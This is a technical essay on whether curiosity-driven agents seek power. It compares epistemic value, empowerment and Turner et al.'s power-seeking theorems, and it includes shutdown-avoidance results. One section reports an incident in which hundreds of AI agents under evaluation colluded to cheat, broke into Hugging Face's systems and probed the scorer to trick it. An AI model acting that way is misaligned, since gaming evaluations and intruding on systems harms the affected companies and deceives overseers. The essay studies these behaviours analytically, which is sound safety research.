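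Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The expected information gain that leads Mentee to defer is the same quantity as epistemic value, so whether this quantity drives an agent to acquire resources depends on how the designer uses it in the agent's decisions.

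### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A recent incident shows AI agents seeking information as a means to an end. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that had been helping one another to cheat.

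In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they were joining to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and access. Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn more about the scorer. All of these steps were aimed at passing the evaluation. An agent that cared only about its score could have reasoned the same way, so no curiosity bonus is needed to explain them.

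The value of information also depends on what an agent believes, and many of these agents wrongly thought the scorer would fail them if it was clear that they had cheated. According to Greenblatt, they got this worry from a paper describing the evaluation. An agent can therefore put great effort into getting information that is worth much less than it expects.

The incident supports the claim that information can be worth pursuing with considerable effort and by unauthorized means, which is stronger than the claim that information is useful. It is weak evidence for instrumental convergence, which concerns agents with a wide range of goals, because these agents had much the same goal and most of the activity came from one internal model. It doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in other settings. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acts. Because the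 incident can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted information for its own sake, it isn't evidence for or against the worry about epistemic value.

### Epistemic value compared with an equal bonus

In the sensor example, suppose an RL agent plans in the same way as the active inference agent and receives a reward of 1 per working step plus an information-gain bonus with coefficient $1/\lambda$. The two agents then always make the same choice, because they value the second sensor equally and give up their task at the same point. Neither the knowledge-seeking agents nor Csaky's argument for capability expansion depends on free energy, so any danger from wanting information as an end applies to both active inference and RL agents.

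The agents people build may still differ, because each approach tends to come with other features. In either field, an agent that plans with a model can seek a sensor it has never had. An agent like VIME has to come across the sensor first, but once it has learned that larger bonuses follow, it can pursue the sensor just as persistently. An active inference agent that looks only one step ahead would never get the sensor, because the step spent acquiring it yields no information.

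The kind of information matters more, because salience can continue after novelty has faded. If the 30 bits changed at random at every step, a second sensor would yield an extra 0.693 nats of salience per step for as long as the agent ran. A standard active inference agent may therefore have a more lasting reason to acquire sensors than an RL agent with a typical novelty bonus, but an RL agent with a salience bonus would have the same lasting reason.

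The attraction is easier for a designer to remove in RL than in active inference. In RL, the designer can set the bonus coefficient to zero without changing the task reward. In active inference, a designer who specifies weak preferences may unintentionally produce an agent in the first row of the table. Sharpening those preferences weakens the attraction but never quite removes it. Removing it completely requires deleting the epistemic term, which leaves an agent that maximizes reward and seeks the second sensor only when it helps with the task.

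## Whether curiosity and power-seeking are the same drive

A curious agent that acquires a second sensor does so to learn more. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make a stronger claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. They argue that an agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty also wants control over its surroundings, even if that control brings no extra reward. They accept that agents may also seek power to secure future reward. If they are right, an AI scientist interested only in the truth could seek power out of curiosity alone.

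Hayashi and Takahashi start from AIXI, an idealized RL agent that plans by searching all possible futures, which no computer could do. Self-AIXI, introduced by Catt and colleagues in 2023, avoids this search by predicting its own future behaviour and estimating the value of each action from experience. Hayashi and Takahashi interpret a term in this agent's objective as empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. They also describe planning as minimizing a free energy that contains empowerment. On their account, an agent that learns to act optimally also learns to maximize its control.

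### Control and information

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. For an agent in state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that results. The maximum is over the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. These probabilities serve only to score the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) warns against reading them as a prediction of behaviour, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls them a "probing policy". Without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. It is zero if every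 action leads to the same next state.

Epistemic value, $I(S;O \mid a)$, is also a mutual information, between hidden states and observations. It measures how much the agent can expect to learn about hidden states from its observations, while empowerment measures how much the agent can affect the world. The two can be equal. A lever that moves the agent to the intended one of two positions 80% of the time gives it an empowerment of 0.193 nats, the same as the information gain from the 80% cue. But an agent that already knows exactly how reliable the lever is has nothing left to learn about it, and its empowerment is still 0.193 nats.

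Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The open room has four cells, and the agent can move to any of them in one step. Its empowerment there is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ nats, but it has nothing to learn because it can already predict the result of every move. In the locked room, the agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero, but it will see a dial that is equally likely to show any of three values. Reading the dial gives it $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats of information. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore enters the open room, and an agent that maximizes information gain enters the locked one. Once the agent has read the dial, it has nothing more to learn in the locked room, whereas its empowerment in the open room stays at 1.386 nats for as long as it can move.

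The original definition of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it senses. If the agent could look away from the dial, its empowerment over its own observations would be $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, but its empowerment over the state of the room would still be zero. A dial with a thousand values would provide 6.9 nats of information, and both empowerment values would stay the same.

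Lidayan and colleagues also classify empowerment and information gain differently. Both bonuses signal the value of information, but empowerment also steers the agent away from positions it would otherwise overrate.

### From uncertainty to options

Hayashi and Takahashi estimate empowerment by way of a guess, $q$, about which actions led to a given outcome. Let $z$ be a sequence of actions, $h$ the history before it and $h'$ the history that results. Then

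$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \frac{q(z \mid h')}{p(z \mid h)}\Big]}_{\text{variational empowerment}} = I(z;h') - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z \mid h')\,\|\,q(z \mid h')\big]\Big].$$

The divergence measures the error of the guess. Hayashi and Takahashi replace $p(z \mid h')$ with the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and $q(z \mid h')$ with $\zeta$, the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. The error then becomes the divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\zeta$, the term they identify in Self-AIXI. This divergence falls to zero as the agent learns to act optimally, and they conclude that the agent's variational empowerment is then at its maximum. Their free energy is approximately a prediction error minus variational empowerment, so minimizing it seems to favour control too.

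The substitution changes what the formula measures. Suppose the agent in the open room chooses among the four cells at random, each with probability one quarter. Once the agent is in the north cell, the probability that it chose north is 1, so the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one is 4 and its logarithm is $\ln 4$. A policy gives the probability of an action before its result is known, which is one quarter here. Putting that in place of the 1 makes the ratio 1 and its logarithm zero, so the agent would have no one-step empowerment in any room. For longer sequences, the substituted formula measures how much the agent's later actions respond to what it observes, which is the world's influence on the agent and the reverse of empowerment.

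Even with the correct distributions, reducing the error of the guess would not make the agent seek control. If the agent is rewarded only for staying in the locked room, the optimal policy is to go in. An agent that follows this policy and predicts its own behaviour perfectly has a divergence of zero, but it has no empowerment once it is in the room. The free energy argument has the same problem, because Hayashi and Takahashi minimize over $q$, which improves the guess without changing the agent's actions.

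They call the divergence an established term of Self-AIXI, but also say that setting its weight $\lambda$ to zero recovers the original objective. The sign of $\lambda$ is inconsistent too. Their rule for choosing actions subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$ from each action's value. If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes the better of two actions 90% of the time and the agent's prediction of its own actions, $\zeta$, gives each 50%, a $\lambda$ of 1 lowers the better action's score by 0.588 and raises the worse one's by 1.609. Their appendix later uses a negative $\lambda$, which would correct this but make the overall loss function reward divergence from the optimal policy.

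The claim that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally is also in doubt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions, and suggests having the agent occasionally act at random. AIXI itself can fail to become optimal if it starts with a bad prior over environments, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Universal intelligence doesn't guarantee power-seeking either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, for some priors that cover every computable environment, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

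Hayashi and Takahashi move from curiosity to control when they write of "empowerment maximization (i.e. curiosity-driven exploration)". Empowerment does involve reducing uncertainty, because $I(A;S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S')$. But this is uncertainty about which action the agent took, which someone could resolve by looking at the result, whereas curiosity concerns uncertainty about the environment. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that computation is unlimited and that the agent can approximate empowerment. None of these assumptions connects the two kinds of uncertainty.

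Their example doesn't separate the drives either. An agent chooses between a region where it has many actions and partial knowledge and a region where it has fewer actions and less information. The first region offers more of both, so the choice doesn't show which drive led the agent to choose it. They add that the first region has more potential for discovering valuable strategies, but an agent that maximizes only reward would choose it for that reason too. They report no experiments, so their case depends on the equations.

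### Options as a means to reward

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give an explanation of power-seeking that doesn't involve curiosity. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest return the agent can expect under reward function $R$. The formula averages over possible reward functions, leaves out the reward for the current state and rescales the result to keep it finite. If the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can go to any of four cells and stay there has a power of 0.8, the expected value of the best of four draws. An agent stuck in one place has a power of 0.5. An unread dial does not change the agent's power, because the theory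 assumes that the agent can see the state.

If the agent instead chooses once between the open room and the locked room, with no way back, it can end up in any of five places, four of them in the open room. Across all the ways of assigning five different rewards to these places, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward enters the open room 80% of the time. It does so because the highest reward is usually there, not because it values having options.

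Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the options an agent has after one action include a copy of its options after another, meaning the same options with the labels of some pairs of states swapped. If the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions, the action that leaves more options is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other. For agents that maximize average reward, the comparison is between two sets of long-run patterns of visits to states. The larger set must include a copy of the smaller, and patterns outside both sets must not share states with either. Turner and colleagues also prove that such agents tend not to end up in any given state forever. Shutdown is often a state that an agent never leaves, so these agents tend to avoid it.

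These results hold for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that they don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most reward functions. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters in a small example.

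In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such counts are of little use for predicting what an actual agent will do. An agent maximizes the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. He gives the example of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. An agent's likely behaviour depends on which goals training tends to produce, and the theorems don't model training. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some reward assignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

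Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 cells and the open room has four, the same counting argument implies that the agent will go to Dreamland in 96% of cases. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger, or a sensible agent would regard all its cells as much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour. He adds that seizing control of humanity is far more extreme than avoiding shutdown and needs a separate argument.

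These objections apply to reward-seeking agents whose goals we don't know, but not to an agent that has empowerment in its objective, because it values options whatever its other goals are. Such an agent would prefer Dreamland, where its empowerment would be $\ln 96 = 4.56$ nats. If curiosity were the same as empowerment, curious agents would seek control, and showing this wouldn't require an argument about most reward functions.

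Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment and power can also rank states differently. Two states may let the agent reach the same number of final outcomes, and so have equal empowerment, even though only one also lets it choose what happens on the way. They suggest measuring the agent's influence over the whole sequence of states, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does.

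### A shared mathematical form

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) gives another reason to think the drives are related. Kiefer argues that active inference, empowerment and the newer maximum occupancy principle all lead agents to seek variety under constraints. Under empowerment, agents seek varied outcomes that they can control. Under active inference, they seek varied states that fit their model and preferences. Under the maximum occupancy principle, they seek varied sequences of actions and states, and reward is a means of staying alive to continue doing so.

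Kiefer argues that minimizing expected free energy without preferences amounts to maximizing empowerment, because the agent chooses states that are informative about its observations. The two rooms are a counterexample. An agent that minimizes expected free energy without preferences chooses the locked room, which offers 1.099 nats of information, while an agent that maximizes empowerment chooses the open one.

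He also derives epistemic value from empowerment, but the derivation contains an error. It writes the mutual information between plans and observations as the entropy of the plans minus the entropy of the observations given the plan. This is correct only if the plans and the observations have the same entropy. In a locked room with four buttons that do nothing and no dial, the formula would give an agent that presses buttons at random an empowerment of 1.386 nats. The correct version starts from the entropy of the observations. If actions affect observations only through the state,

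$$H(O) = \underbrace{I(A;O)}_{\text{control}} + \underbrace{I(S;O \mid A)}_{\text{epistemic value}} + \underbrace{H(O \mid S)}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

The agent's next observation can vary because of its own choice, something it doesn't know, or noise. The table adds a third room, where a screen shows one of two pictures at random, and applies to an agent that is equally likely to choose each action.

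| Room | Total variety | Control | Epistemic value | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, four known cells | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked, unread dial | 1.099 | 0 | 1.099 | 0 |
| Locked, random pictures | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

If the total is fixed, each additional nat of epistemic value reduces the sum of control and ambiguity by one nat. The objectives have a similar form because each starts with variety and subtracts part of it, but agents behave differently depending on which part is subtracted.

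The occupancy principle shows how much a small change to the formula can matter. At each step, it rewards

$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s,a).$$

An agent with a positive $\beta$ favors actions with unpredictable results, while one with a negative $\beta$ avoids them and behaves much like an agent that maximizes empowerment. Kiefer points out that experiments comparing the three approaches let the agent see the full state, so ambiguity could not affect its choices. Some of these experiments also set $\beta$ to zero, which rewards variety only in actions.

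Whether an agent avoids death depends on how it is modelled. Occupancy-seeking agents avoid death in simulations because researchers represent it as a state where nothing more happens. Kiefer argues that in a physically realistic model, the agent's breakdown would increase entropy, so such an agent should be drawn to death unless something in its model separates it from its surroundings. An active inference agent avoids death because it prefers the conditions it needs to survive. Kiefer's account helps relate these theories, but it doesn't imply that a curious agent would seek control.

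### When learning requires control

Learning can increase an agent's control, so a curious agent may become more powerful without seeking power. Suppose each of two buttons opens a different door, and the agent doesn't know which button opens which door. It considers both arrangements equally likely, so it calculates its empowerment as zero. Pressing one button reveals the arrangement, an information gain of 0.693 nats, and the agent's calculated empowerment rises to 0.693 nats. Turner and colleagues describe a similar effect in an environment with five possible final states. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

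The two drives favour the same actions when the agent needs control to run informative experiments. Suppose each cell of the open room has a closed box containing an unknown bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent confined to one cell has no empowerment over its position and can learn 0.693 nats by opening its box. A key to the other cells would raise its empowerment to 1.386 nats and the information it could eventually collect to 2.773 nats. A curious agent and an empowerment-seeking agent would both want the key, and both would have a reason to stay in operation. Turner and colleagues note that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy its curiosity.

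Hayashi and Takahashi's AI scientist would be in the same position if its experiments required a laboratory. Their warning would then apply, but the scientist would seek control as a means to knowledge, much as Turner and colleagues' agents seek options as a means to reward.

The agents behave differently once they have opened all the boxes. The curious agent has no further use for the key, while the empowerment-seeking agent still has a reason to keep it. One could therefore test which drive an agent has by checking whether it gives up access after it has finished learning. The test works only if the contents of the boxes stay fixed. If they change, salience gives the curious agent a lasting reason to keep the key.
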